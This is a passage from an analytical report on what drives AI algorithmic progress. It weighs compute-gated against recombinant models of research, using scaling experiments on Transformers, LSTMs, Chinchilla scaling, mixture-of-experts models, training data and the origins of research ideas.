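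If ideas came from a single pool in which every method gave the same gain at all scales, more compute would still allow more tests, but larger tests would not make good ideas easier to recognise. A threefold gain discovered two years late would still be a threefold gain. When gains depend on scale, the same idea might give a threefold gain now and a hundredfold gain later, in larger runs.

Large gains are also easier to see. A new method usually competes with an old one that engineers have spent years tuning, and that tuning can hide a small advantage. Forethought imagines a world where nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026. In training runs of today's size, even a badly built Transformer would beat the LSTM, the design it replaced, by perhaps a hundredfold, compared with a thousandfold for a well-built one. Researchers would hardly need good judgement to notice it. More compute can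 therefore partly replace what researchers call taste, the ability to guess which ideas are worth pursuing.

The full set of possible methods could be fixed from the start, and growing compute would simply reveal more of it. To an outside observer, this would look much like a growing space, though it would not require any recombination.

The pools also make it harder to predict progress at constant compute. If past gains came mostly from opening new pools, progress without new pools should be slower than the historical record suggests. But Forethought points out that the pools may not be equally large. If compute stopped growing at 10³² operations per run, researchers might have far more left to find than if it stopped at 10²⁷. Forethought leans towards larger pools at larger scales, partly by analogy with brains, though this is weak evidence about algorithms. Humans can do many calculations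 that no other primate can, with what is largely a scaled-up primate brain.

### Ideas that pay off only in large runs

Ho and colleagues, in their work on a common scale for benchmarks, distinguish two ways algorithms could improve. Suppose a model's capability is *k* × log *T* + *b*, where *T* is compute. An improvement that raises *b* adds the same amount of capability at every level of compute, while one that raises *k* adds more at higher levels, so developers with larger compute budgets gain more from it. Ho and colleagues' main estimates assume that all progress raised *b*.

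Cunningham and colleagues consider a more extreme case. Forecasters usually assume that capability depends on effective compute, so that *C* = *A* × *T*, where *A* is algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues replace this with

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Better algorithms now help only until *A* reaches *T*. Suppose *T* is 100, in suitable units. Raising *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* further to 1,000 does nothing, because capability cannot exceed *T*². If compute then rises tenfold to 1,000, the unused improvement in algorithms takes effect and capability rises a hundredfold, to one million.

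The jump would mislead anyone who estimated algorithmic efficiency in the usual way, as *C* divided by *T*. That ratio rises from 100 to 1,000 when compute rises, even though nobody has discovered anything. In this model, growing compute and a few old ideas could produce an entire record of algorithmic progress.

The formula, taken literally, fits the standard estimates poorly. If compute had been the limit all along, measured efficiency would have grown as fast as training compute, four- to fivefold a year, but the standard estimate is threefold. The interval around that estimate is wide, and a milder version of the formula fits well. If usable efficiency were limited to *T*^0.7 instead of *T*, it would grow about threefold a year. So the growth rates neither establish nor rule out a payoff gate.

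Cunningham and colleagues offer another reading of the evidence that gains depend on scale. Researchers may have found methods that work best in large runs because they expected compute to keep growing and looked for methods to suit. Economists call this directed technical change. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that nobody has an incentive to look for algorithms they could neither use nor validate, and that this is why we are not in the position of knowing how to build a superintelligent machine but lacking the compute to run it. If compute stopped growing, the same incentives would favour methods that get more out of small runs. Barnett likewise expects that strict caps could shift research towards ideas that need less compute.

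On this reading, the methods found so far reflect where researchers looked and are weak evidence about what remains elsewhere. Small-scale methods may be plentiful but neglected. One reason to doubt this is that many academic researchers have always had small budgets, and so a strong incentive to find large gains for small models. But they also had far fewer resources than the leading laboratories, so their record is only a partial test of what a well-funded search would find. The direction of research may also not be entirely a matter of choice, since redirecting the search to small runs would achieve little if few good methods exist for them.

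### An illustration with 20 components

An example with invented numbers shows how compute gates could interact with recombination. Researchers start with 20 components, such as network designs and training methods. Each tenfold rise in training compute makes four more components useful. Five percent of all pairs of components work, and each working pair multiplies algorithmic efficiency by 1.2. Researchers can test 50 pairs a year. For now, a working pair does not become a new component.

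| Training compute | Components | New pairs | Working pairs among them | Gain in efficiency from finding them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 20 | 190 | 9.5 | 5.7-fold |
| 10 times | 24 | 86 | 4.3 | 2.2-fold |
| 100 times | 28 | 102 | 5.1 | 2.5-fold |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 118 | 5.9 | 2.9-fold |
| 10,000 times | 36 | 134 | 6.7 | 3.4-fold |

Each tenfold rise in computing power adds more possible pairs than the one before, because the four new components can each pair with every existing component. The first rise adds 80 pairs that combine a new component with an old one and six pairs that combine two new components.

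Fifty tests a year yield 2.5 working pairs on average. Each working pair multiplies efficiency by 1.2, so efficiency grows by 1.2^2.5, or 1.58-fold, a year. Testing the 86 pairs from the first tenfold rise in compute takes about 1.7 years. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the next tenfold rise arrives after 1.5 years, so the backlog of untested pairs grows. The visibility and payoff gates then make pairs available faster than the testing gate lets them through, and efficiency rises 58% a year for as long as compute keeps growing.

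The supply behaves differently if working pairs become components themselves. Each test removes one pair from the untested stock. With probability *p* the test succeeds, and the new component can pair with all *n* existing ones. The expected change in the stock per test is therefore

*pn* − 1

The number of untested pairs grows whenever the hit rate times the number of components exceeds 1. At a hit rate of 5%, that requires more than 20 components, so the example starts exactly at the threshold. The first 20 tests use up 20 pairs and produce one success on average, which creates 20 new pairs. There are now 21 components, so the next 20 tests use up 20 pairs and create 21. If compute stays constant, researchers have 30 components and 235 untested pairs after four years and 200 tests, up from 190 pairs at the start. After eight years, they have 40 components and 380 untested pairs.

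Starting with fewer components doesn't necessarily stop research. If it starts with 12, the number of untested pairs falls from 66 to 30 by the time there are 20 components, then starts to rise. If it starts with ten, the average path runs out of pairs before it reaches 20 components. This is why, in the earlier example of repeated rounds, the number of ideas times the success rate had to exceed only about one half.

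This result depends heavily on the hit rate staying at 5%. If the rate halved every time the number of components doubled, *pn* would never change, and a stock that started at the threshold would stay the same size. The result also depends on the new components working at the existing scale. If most of them needed larger runs before they could combine with anything, the stock would depend on compute. As in Weitzman's model, a bigger backlog does not by itself speed up progress.

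### Different predictions

The models overlap because compute gates can limit access to ideas in either a fixed pool or a recombinant space. Experiments could still detect differences between their simplest versions. In the table, the fixed-pool and recombinant models have no compute gates except the compute needed for tests, and the compute-gated model assumes no recombination.

| | Fixed-pool model | Recombinant model | Compute-gated model |
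|---|---|---|---|
| Gains by scale | A method gives about the same compute-equivalent gain in small and large runs. | Gains need not change with scale, but they depend on which other methods a developer already uses. | Many gains grow with training compute, and some methods are useless or harmful in small runs. |
| Interaction between methods | Methods do not need each other. Their combined gain is at most the product of their separate gains, and less if they remove the same waste. | Some methods work only together, or gain more together than the product of their separate gains. New methods often build on recent ones. | Methods interact mainly with the amount of compute. The best set of methods changes as runs get larger. |
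| Returns at fixed compute | Each further proportional gain takes more tests than the last, with no sudden stop. | Tests keep producing successes at a steady rate if the hit rate holds, and each success adds new combinations to try. | Gains run down as researchers exhaust what works at that scale, then pick up when compute rises. |

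## Do algorithmic gains depend on the amount of compute?

If compute limits which ideas help, the same improvement should give a larger compute-equivalent gain in a larger training run. Researchers can check this by training models of several sizes with an old method and a new one. Gundlach and colleagues ran the main experiment of this kind for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, to find out which inventions accounted for the estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023.

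The researchers started with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Normalisation keeps the numbers in a network in a stable range, and moving it earlier in each layer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. AdamW, a newer rule for adjusting the parameters, reduced it by a factor of 1.67 compared with plain gradient descent, and a newer way of encoding word order by 1.44. The other changes each gave less than 1.2. All of them together, including the switch to the Transformer itself, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Including published estimates for improvements the researchers had not tested raises the total to about 76, which is still almost 300 times too small.

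### Transformers against LSTMs

The missing factor could come from gains that grow with scale. To find out, Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer with the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, the standard design for language before 2017. An LSTM reads text in order and carries a running memory, while a Transformer compares the words in a passage directly. They trained LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million on the same web text. For each design, they fitted a curve to the lowest loss reached at each level of training compute *C*:

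*L* = 1.9 + *A* × *C*^(−*α*)

Here 1.9 is the estimated floor, *A* is a constant, and the exponent *α* measures how quickly the loss approaches the floor. The exponent was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers, so the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. A Transformer trained with 10¹⁵ operations matches an LSTM trained with 7.9 times as many. At about 3 × 10¹⁶ operations, the factor is 29.

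Setting the two curves equal gives the compute an LSTM needs to match a Transformer trained with *T* operations. That compute is proportional to *T*^(0.093/0.067), or *T*^1.39. The gain is that amount divided by *T*, so it is proportional to *T*^0.39 and grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold rise in compute.

The gains from later inventions hardly grew with compute. When Gundlach and colleagues replaced four newer components of the Transformer with older ones, the exponent fell only to 0.089. Taken at face value, that difference means the advantage of the newer components would not quite double if compute rose a millionfold.

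The comparison depends on how well the LSTMs were trained. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, separately for each design, and they checked that one layer worked better than two. But researchers spent years learning to scale Transformers and have published very little on scaling LSTMs. Corrections to an LSTM also reached back over only 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the Transformers could use 128. With better settings, the LSTM's curve might be steeper and the Transformer's gain might grow more slowly. Similarly, plain gradient descent seemed far worse than newer rules for training Transformers until researchers found settings that nearly closed the gap. But Droppo and Elibol also found a steeper curve for Transformers than for LSTMs in speech models, so the difference probably doesn't come from this setup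 alone.

### Dividing compute between parameters and text

The other large scale-dependent improvement came from dividing compute differently between model size and training text, without a new network. A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and training text should grow at about the same rate, a rule researchers call Chinchilla scaling after the model that demonstrated it.

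The two rules diverge enormously in large runs. With 10²⁴ operations, the Kaplan rule gives a model of 1.2 trillion parameters trained on 140 billion tokens. The Chinchilla formula gives 41 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens. Gundlach and colleagues did not train such models. They took the Chinchilla scaling law as correct and calculated how much compute a developer would waste by following the Kaplan rule. Their formula gives these gains from switching:

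| Training compute | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 |
| 10²² | 3.4 |
| 10²⁴ | 18 |

It is unclear how much of this gain the industry actually made, because for many models nobody outside the lab knows which rule the developers followed.

### The total by 2023

The training compute of notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year and reached roughly 1.3 × 10²² operations in 2023. Extrapolated to that level, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers is worth a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla correction 3.7. Everything else Gundlach and colleagues counted is worth 2.6, and the product is about 3,360. Since gains multiply, they used logarithms to work out each one's share. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total and the Transformer alone for 72%. (Early commentaries, including those by Epoch AI and Forethought, quote larger gains from the paper's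 first version.)

A 3,360-fold gain over 11 years is about 2.1-fold a year, compared with 2.8-fold in the standard estimate, and leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. In runs of only 10¹⁶ operations, the gain over the decade might have been 20-fold, less than the roughly 32-fold gain hardware would have made at the pace of Moore's law.

These totals rest on a long extrapolation. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho objects that the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues stop about five orders of magnitude short of the scale their conclusions concern, and that the dependence on scale might change over that range. Gundlach and colleagues tested the effect of making the gap between the two exponents a quarter smaller or larger, with the curves still matching the experiments at 10¹⁶ operations. The total then ranges from 485 to 35,860, but the two scale-dependent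 changes still account for most of it. The 88% share is therefore more robust than the total of 3,360, provided that the curves stay straight.

### Why the rate depends on the reference

When gains grow with scale, even the rate of algorithmic progress depends on which old method one compares with. Suppose that a developer trains the same kind of model every year and only increases the compute, by 4.1-fold each time. The model is a mixture-of-experts Transformer, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. A dense Transformer uses all of them. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the mixture-of-experts design is worth a constant factor of 2 over a dense Transformer, and they calculate that its gain over an LSTM grows 63% a year. If that gain starts at 1,000, an invented figure, the record looks like this:

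| Year | Training compute | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a dense Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 1,630 | 2 |
| 2 | 17 | 2,660 | 2 |
| 3 | 69 | 4,330 | 2 |

Measured against LSTMs, algorithms improve 63% a year. Measured against dense Transformers, they don't improve at all. Both columns are correct, and the developer has invented nothing in either. (The rounded exponents given earlier would make the first rate about 73%.)

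If compute stopped growing after year 3, the gain over an LSTM would stay at 4,330. The 63% annual progress would stop at once, even if researchers were as productive as before. The historical estimates may include a good deal of this kind of progress.

### Methods that hurt small models

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* offers a wider but rougher test. It classifies an advance as compute-dependent if the advance does little good, or does harm, at low compute but brings a large benefit at high compute, and as compute-independent if it helps about equally at both. The paper estimates from published results a gain of 20 to 50 for the Transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture-of-experts models, and classifies both as compute-dependent. The gains it attributes to compute-independent advances in training are below 2.

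The researchers then trained small versions of GPT-2 at two sizes for 50,000 steps. They tested two compute-dependent methods that simplify attention, the operation by which a Transformer compares tokens. They also tested three compute-independent methods: layer normalisation, rotary embeddings (a way of encoding word order) and FlashAttention, which does the same attention arithmetic faster.

| Method | Class | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
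|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention | independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

A laboratory that could train only the smaller model would have rejected both methods in the first two rows. Their disadvantage shrank at the larger size, but neither had a gain above 1 there either. The combined gain of the supposedly scale-independent methods fell by almost half at the larger size, so they also depended on scale, but in the opposite direction.

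The gain reported for sparse attention is also inconsistent with the losses. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.42, compared with 3.54 for the unmodified model. By the paper's own definition, a method that reaches a lower loss in the same number of steps should have a gain above 1, but the paper reports 0.96. The experiment tested only two model sizes and has this inconsistency, so it supports little more than the claim that some useful methods look bad in small models.

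### Mixture-of-experts models

The evidence on mixture-of-experts models is stronger because several groups have trained hundreds of them. In these models, some layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The model can therefore have many more parameters with almost no extra arithmetic per token.

Mixture-of-experts models seem to outperform dense ones only above a certain amount of training compute. In *Slicing and Dicing*, Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 models. With 10 or 20 million parameters active for each token, mixture-of-experts models lost to dense ones in every configuration. From 50 million upwards, even badly configured ones often won. The researchers then trained the 10-million models on 20 times as much data and the 20-million models on five times as much, which raised their compute to about the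 level of the 50-million models. Their results became similar too, so the threshold seems to depend on compute rather than model size.

Researchers once disagreed about whether the advantage keeps growing above that threshold. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, tested models of up to 200 billion parameters and found that experts helped at every size, but less as models grew. But they had trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, argued that this left the large models undertrained, and that mixture-of-experts models need longer training before their advantage appears. When they varied the amount of text and the size of the experts, the trend reversed. They estimated that a dense model would need 20 times as much compute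 to match a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10²⁰ operations, and over 40 times as much beyond 10²⁵.

The reversal is also a reason for caution about the LSTM comparison. One fixed setting was apparently enough to give Clark and colleagues' trend the wrong sign, even though they used far larger models than Gundlach and colleagues did.

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, used experiments with at most 3 × 10²⁰ operations to predict a more than sevenfold gain at 10²². To test this, they trained a mixture-of-experts model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model did slightly better with less than a seventh of the compute.

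Forethought uses these results to argue that Gundlach and colleagues understate scale dependence by giving mixture-of-experts models a constant gain of 2. Replacing 2 with 7 would raise their total from 3,360 to nearly 12,000. But the total covers a period that ends in 2023, and the designs with the largest gains came out in 2024 and 2025, so the higher figure doesn't apply to that period.

The gain from mixture-of-experts models also grows slowly. The figures from Krajewski and colleagues imply that it rises about 15% for each tenfold increase in compute, and the formula from Tian and colleagues implies about 25% for the design they tested. By comparison, the Transformer's gain over the LSTM rises 140% for the same increase. When training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, the growing advantage of mixture-of-experts models adds perhaps 9 to 18% a year to measured efficiency. *Generalization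 and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives a theory in which more experts mainly change the constants in the scaling law, not the exponents. If that theory is right, the gain would eventually level off.

### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues did not vary the training data, and they measured loss on a single collection of text, so their results cannot show the value of data chosen to teach a particular skill. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that such data explains most of the recent gains. Qwen3 has almost the same architecture as the older Llama 2 but performs far better, which Millidge attributes almost entirely to a larger training set that is much closer to the tasks in the tests. Millidge bases this argument on experience in the field, not detailed measurements, but proposes an experiment that could settle it: training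 old and new designs on both old and new data with the same compute.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a small version of this experiment. They took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ operations, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better recipes improved it 3.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the sum of these two gains. The newest recipe and the newest data together improved efficiency by about 1.57-fold a year, roughly half the standard estimate of threefold.

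In a rough breakdown, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also attributes more of the gain to better data than to better learning algorithms. Seven years after GPT-2, the small model nanochat matched its score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks at a 600th of the cost. The author guesses that better data contributed a factor of 8 and better learning algorithms a factor of 5, with cheaper hardware and faster code making up the rest.

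Patel and Han's result does not conflict with the 88% share of scale-dependent gains, because their experiment excludes the two changes that account for that share. It starts in 2019, when the Transformer was already standard, and it uses the best balance of parameters and text for every recipe. A major purpose of newer recipes is also to keep very large runs stable and fast, which small runs don't test. The two findings cover different years and measures of performance, so their percentages can't be combined into one breakdown.

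Gains from data may depend on scale too, but shrink as compute grows. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which found that filtering out poor text helps at low compute but hurts when there is enough compute. Patel and Han suspect the same. A large model can still learn from mediocre text, and strict filtering leaves so little text that the model must be trained on it many times. But some of the gain does seem to persist in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues mention a comparison at 10²⁰ to 10²² operations in which researchers reported a tenfold gain for their best collection of text, although most older web collections were within a factor of three of each other. Epoch AI adds that models had recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent methods.

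If progress comes mainly from data, it would suffer less in the short term if training compute stopped growing. But data is limited too. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han tested were selected from the same web crawl, and they describe better selection as using up a finite stock, which makes it a fixed pool. Developers can add to that pool by paying experts for new examples or by generating text with other models, but Patel and Han tested neither method.

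### Reinforcement learning

Much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning after pretraining. In the version used for reasoning, a model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Neither Gundlach and colleagues nor Patel and Han tested reinforcement learning, and Forethought knows of no measurement of how the gain from it varies with compute.

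The gain may depend on scale because training needs successes to reinforce. In 100 attempts, a model that solves one problem in ten will produce about ten successes, while a model that solves one in 100,000 will almost certainly produce none and have nothing to learn from. Forethought also points to studies in which small models stop improving much earlier than larger ones. Epoch AI cites work by Khatri and colleagues in which better reinforcement-learning algorithms changed the slope of the training curve.

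But better data, as well as size, can make a starting model good enough for reinforcement learning to work. Millidge makes this point about reasoning models, whose pretraining had already taught them enough to succeed some of the time. The evidence supports the weaker claim that reinforcement learning needs a capable starting model, rather than the claim that its gains keep growing with compute.

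### Using an idea and finding it

If a gain grows with scale, compute limits how much the idea helps, but researchers may not need a lot of compute to find it. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, makes the stronger claim that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, which Josephson co-authored, is more cautious and says that researchers may often first identify compute-dependent advances in small experiments.

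The Transformer fits the cautious version. Its inventors' smaller model beat the best earlier system for translating English into German with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations instead of 7.7 × 10¹⁹, a 23-fold reduction. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations, which a single high-end AI chip can now perform in seconds. So the Transformer, which accounts for most of the progress they measured, was easy to recognize as an improvement at a tiny scale, and growing compute mainly made it more valuable.

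The Chinchilla correction was much harder to see. It saved no compute at 10¹⁹ operations, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that it took years to appear because it mattered little until runs became huge and because finding it took many expensive runs. But limited compute was only part of the obstacle. Later researchers traced the original error partly to the small size of Kaplan's models, but also to parameters left out of the count and a badly chosen setting at the start of training. More careful work could have fixed the last two without larger runs.

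Large runs also show which ideas fail at scale. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Researchers without large runs would therefore struggle to tell which of their successes to keep. But Josephson thinks medium-sized experiments, on dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, probably give enough information to identify promising compute-dependent ideas without constant frontier runs. If that is right, a cap on the largest runs would reduce the gains from new ideas long before it stopped researchers from finding them.

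## Does AI research advance by recombination?

Scaling experiments measure how much a method helps at a given size, but they don't show how researchers came up with it. If new methods mostly come from combining old ones, the papers that introduced them should show this. Two recent projects searched large numbers of AI papers for such combinations, but both had to rely on authors' accounts of their own work.

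### How papers describe their origins

In *CHIMERA*, Sternlicht and Hope (2025) extracted combinations of ideas from the abstracts of AI papers. They looked for blends, in which a paper joins methods or concepts, and inspirations, in which an idea from one area suggests a solution in another. For example, one paper blends deep learning with archaeological knowledge to date bronzes, and another has robots explore unknown terrain the way sheepdogs herd a flock. Sternlicht and Hope trained a small language model on 580 abstracts labelled by two annotators, then used it to extract 18,586 blends and 9,578 inspirations from abstracts dated 2019 to 2024. Fewer than one blend in ten crossed the boundary between disciplines, so when AI researchers join methods, they mostly take them from their own field. Inspirations crossed that boundary 54% of the time.

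These counts do not give the share of AI papers that recombine ideas. The annotators found no recombination in 311 of their 580 abstracts, even though a filter had already selected abstracts with words such as "combines" or "inspired". They counted a combination only if the authors presented it as central to the work. A paper that replaced one part of a network and described the result as a new architecture would not count. The model also made mistakes. A second language model accepted about 81% of the 2,000 extracted combinations it checked.

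Past combinations help predict later ones. Sternlicht and Hope gave a search model a research problem and one half of a combination, and had it rank candidates for the other half. The model put the correct answer in its top ten 6% of the time before training on their collection and 18% of the time after. In Agrawal and colleagues' model of research, better prediction of this kind speeds up discovery. But Sternlicht and Hope's model predicted which combinations researchers would choose and publish, not which ones would work well.

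Liu, Harmon and Zhang (2026), in *Sci-Reasoning*, studied only leading papers. They took 3,819 that the three main machine-learning conferences had chosen for talks or spotlight presentations between 2023 and 2025. The language model GPT-5 read each paper, named the earlier works behind it and wrote a short account of how the paper built on them. From a sample of these accounts, a language model derived 15 patterns of thinking and then assigned a main pattern to every paper. The three most common were:

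| Pattern | Share of papers | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| Gap-driven reframing | 24.2% | Treated a known failure as a requirement and restated the problem so that other methods fitted it |
| Cross-domain synthesis | 18.0% | Adapted a method from another field |
| Representation shift | 10.5% | Replaced the basic units of a problem, such as pixels or words |

Another 4% mainly assembled systems from separate modules. If only these and cross-domain synthesis count as recombination, the share is about 22%. If any paper that draws on several earlier works counts, the share is close to 100%, but this is partly a result of the method. GPT-5 was instructed to name five to seven works that led directly to each paper and to explain why the paper was a natural next step, so even an accidental discovery would appear to follow naturally from at least five earlier works.

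Liu and colleagues acknowledge that papers show how researchers justify their ideas, which may differ from how they found them. Published papers also leave out most failures. The recombinant model depends on the share of combinations that work, which nobody can calculate from successes alone.

In a further test, Liu and colleagues gave language models the predecessors of each of 77 papers and asked for ten research ideas each time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced an idea that matched the actual paper in 49% of cases. So a combination may be fairly easy to guess once someone has chosen which earlier papers to combine. But the predecessors came from an analysis of the finished paper. Without that help, a researcher choosing five of just 1,000 earlier papers would have about eight trillion possible combinations.

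Patent records avoid some of this bias, because the patent office rather than the inventor assigns the technology codes. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Strumsky and colleagues, 2015) studied American patents from 1790 to 2010 and found that new codes had become much rarer, while the proportion of patents that introduced a new combination of codes, whether or not the combination was useful, stayed roughly constant. This agrees with Bellina and colleagues' finding that patents grew mostly by combining known technologies.

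All of this evidence is consistent with a fixed-pool model, since the techniques in the pool may themselves be combinations of a fixed set of parts. Recombinant growth also requires successful combinations to become ingredients fast enough to maintain the supply of good new combinations. Sternlicht and Hope recorded the date of each combination, so someone could measure how soon a new method appears in further combinations. The hard part would be recognising the same method under different names.

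### Where the Transformer came from

The Transformer is a good case to examine because it accounts for most of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues measured. Vaswani and colleagues introduced it in June 2017, in *Attention Is All You Need*, and most of its parts were then less than three years old:

| Part | What it does | Earlier use |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Lets the network draw on the most relevant words | Translation with recurrent networks, 2014 |
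| Encoder and decoder | Reads one sentence, then writes another | Translation, 2014 |
| Adam | Adjusts the parameters during training | General training method, 2014 |
| Residual connections | Add a layer's input to its output, so that very deep networks can learn | Image recognition, 2015 |
| Self-attention | Relates the words of one text to each other | Reading and comparing sentences, 2016 |
| Layer normalisation | Keeps the numbers in the network in a stable range | Recurrent networks, 2016 |

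Vaswani and colleagues added several ideas of their own. They ran multiple attention operations side by side, scaled the attention scores, and encoded word order with waves of different lengths. In their tests, using one attention operation per layer instead of eight lowered a standard translation score by 0.9 points, but replacing the waves with a learned encoding made little difference.

Earlier translation systems attached attention to a recurrent network, which reads words in order. Vaswani and colleagues' boldest step was to remove the recurrent network. In Jones's recipe model, this still counts as a new combination because each ingredient can be in or out. Parikh and colleagues had already used attention without recurrence in 2016 to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and one of them, Jakob Uszkoreit, was also among the inventors of the Transformer.

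The Transformer appeared 11 months after layer normalisation, the last part in the table. We would expect a short delay like this if inventions soon follow their last missing part. But the delay depends on which parts were necessary. If an earlier form of normalisation would have worked, the last necessary part was self-attention, and the delay was more than a year. Anyone who draws up the list today also knows which parts to look for, whereas researchers in 2016 had hundreds of other recent methods to choose from.

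A lack of compute probably didn't delay the Transformer, since it beats the LSTM even in tiny runs that were affordable years before 2017. Researchers lacked a reason to look for such a design. In 2015, Greff and colleagues compared eight variants of the LSTM in about 5,400 training runs and found none that was clearly better than the standard design. The pool of LSTM improvements looked almost empty, but two years later a different design, the Transformer, made the LSTM obsolete.

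### Whether gains compound

If methods build on each other, some should produce larger gains together than their separate gains would suggest. Gundlach and colleagues compared the combined gain from the changes they tested with the product of the separate gains. By that product, a modern Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but they measured only 7.9 times, and they call the gains "sub-multiplicative".

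This seems to count against strong complementarity, as if the methods overlapped and removed some of the same waste. But the conclusion depends on how one measures a separate gain. Gundlach and colleagues removed newer components from a modern model one at a time, rather than adding them one at a time to an old model. Invented numbers for two methods, A and B, show why this matters:

| Relationship | Gain from A alone | Gain from B alone | Gain from both | Product of gains when added singly | Product of losses when removed singly |
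|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Overlapping | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| Dependent on each other | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 9 |

If A and B overlap, removing either one loses nothing, because the other provides the same gain. If each is useless without the other, removing either one loses the whole threefold gain, so the two losses multiply to 9. When the product of the losses exceeds the combined gain, it therefore suggests that A and B depend on each other rather than overlap.

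Nearly all of the discrepancy comes from four components introduced after the original Transformer: a new activation function, a new form and position of normalisation, a new encoding of word order and a new schedule for the learning rate. Based on the effect of removing each one separately, the four together should improve efficiency by a factor of 3.55, but replacing all four at once reduced it by a factor of only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting the engine of a Model T into a modern car, where it might work much worse than it did in the Model T because the parts are adapted to each other. Similarly, the optimiser Adam makes Transformers more efficient, but most of the best LSTMs used other optimisers.

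The result weakly supports complementarity, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The prediction of 3.55 is 167% too high based on fitted curves, but only about 31% too high based on individual training runs. The researchers adjusted the learning rate after each replacement but kept other settings that suited the modern model. Some older components may have done badly because of those settings, rather than because the components they work best with were missing.

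*Rethinking LLM Advancement* reports an experiment that added methods to an older model and found almost no interaction between them. The separate gains from layer normalisation and rotary embeddings multiply to 3.44 in the smaller model and 1.92 in the larger. When the two methods were used together, along with FlashAttention, which only does the same arithmetic faster, the gains were 3.48 and 1.80.

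These experiments cannot show how often possible methods complement each other, because they tested only methods that developers had already adopted. Developers keep a change if it improves the model they have, so the methods that survive tend to fit together. A method that works only in combination with another that nobody has tried would fail its first test, and researchers would probably not publish it. The experiments may therefore overstate how well methods in general fit together, while missing the methods that depend most on others.

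A better experiment would train models with every combination of several methods, including rejected ones. Four methods would require 16 models and ten would require 1,024, before any repetition or tuning. This might be feasible at the small model sizes Gundlach and colleagues used.

### Ideas that came late

The history of AI offers another test of whether compute limits which ideas are useful. If it does, some ideas should go unused for years after publication, then spread once computers are powerful enough. If the difficulty lies in finding ideas, some should appear long after researchers could have tested them.

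Mixture-of-experts models fit the compute gate fairly well. Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues proposed the idea in 1991. Shazeer and colleagues used it in a language model with up to 137 billion parameters in 2017, but it became common in leading models only in the 2020s. In experiments by Li and colleagues, mixture-of-experts language models performed worse than dense ones at the smallest sizes, so researchers in the 1990s would have had little reason to use them for language. Even now, Gundlach and colleagues left them out of their own small experiments, partly because routing text and balancing the load between experts is hard at that scale.

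Computers became faster during the 26-year delay, but missing ideas also explain part of it. The 1991 version ran all of its experts on every training example, so it saved no arithmetic. Shazeer and colleagues sent each example to only a few experts and added a way to balance the load among them.

Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across a whole image, took almost as long to become widely used. Yann LeCun and colleagues trained one to read handwritten digits in 1989, and banks used later versions to read cheques. The method spread through computer vision only after 2012, when Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained a much larger network on 1.2 million photographs, using two graphics cards for about six days. Small networks had shown the method's benefit for decades, so compute limited how useful the idea was, not whether anyone could find it. The 2012 network also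 needed a large set of labelled photographs, which did not exist before 2009.

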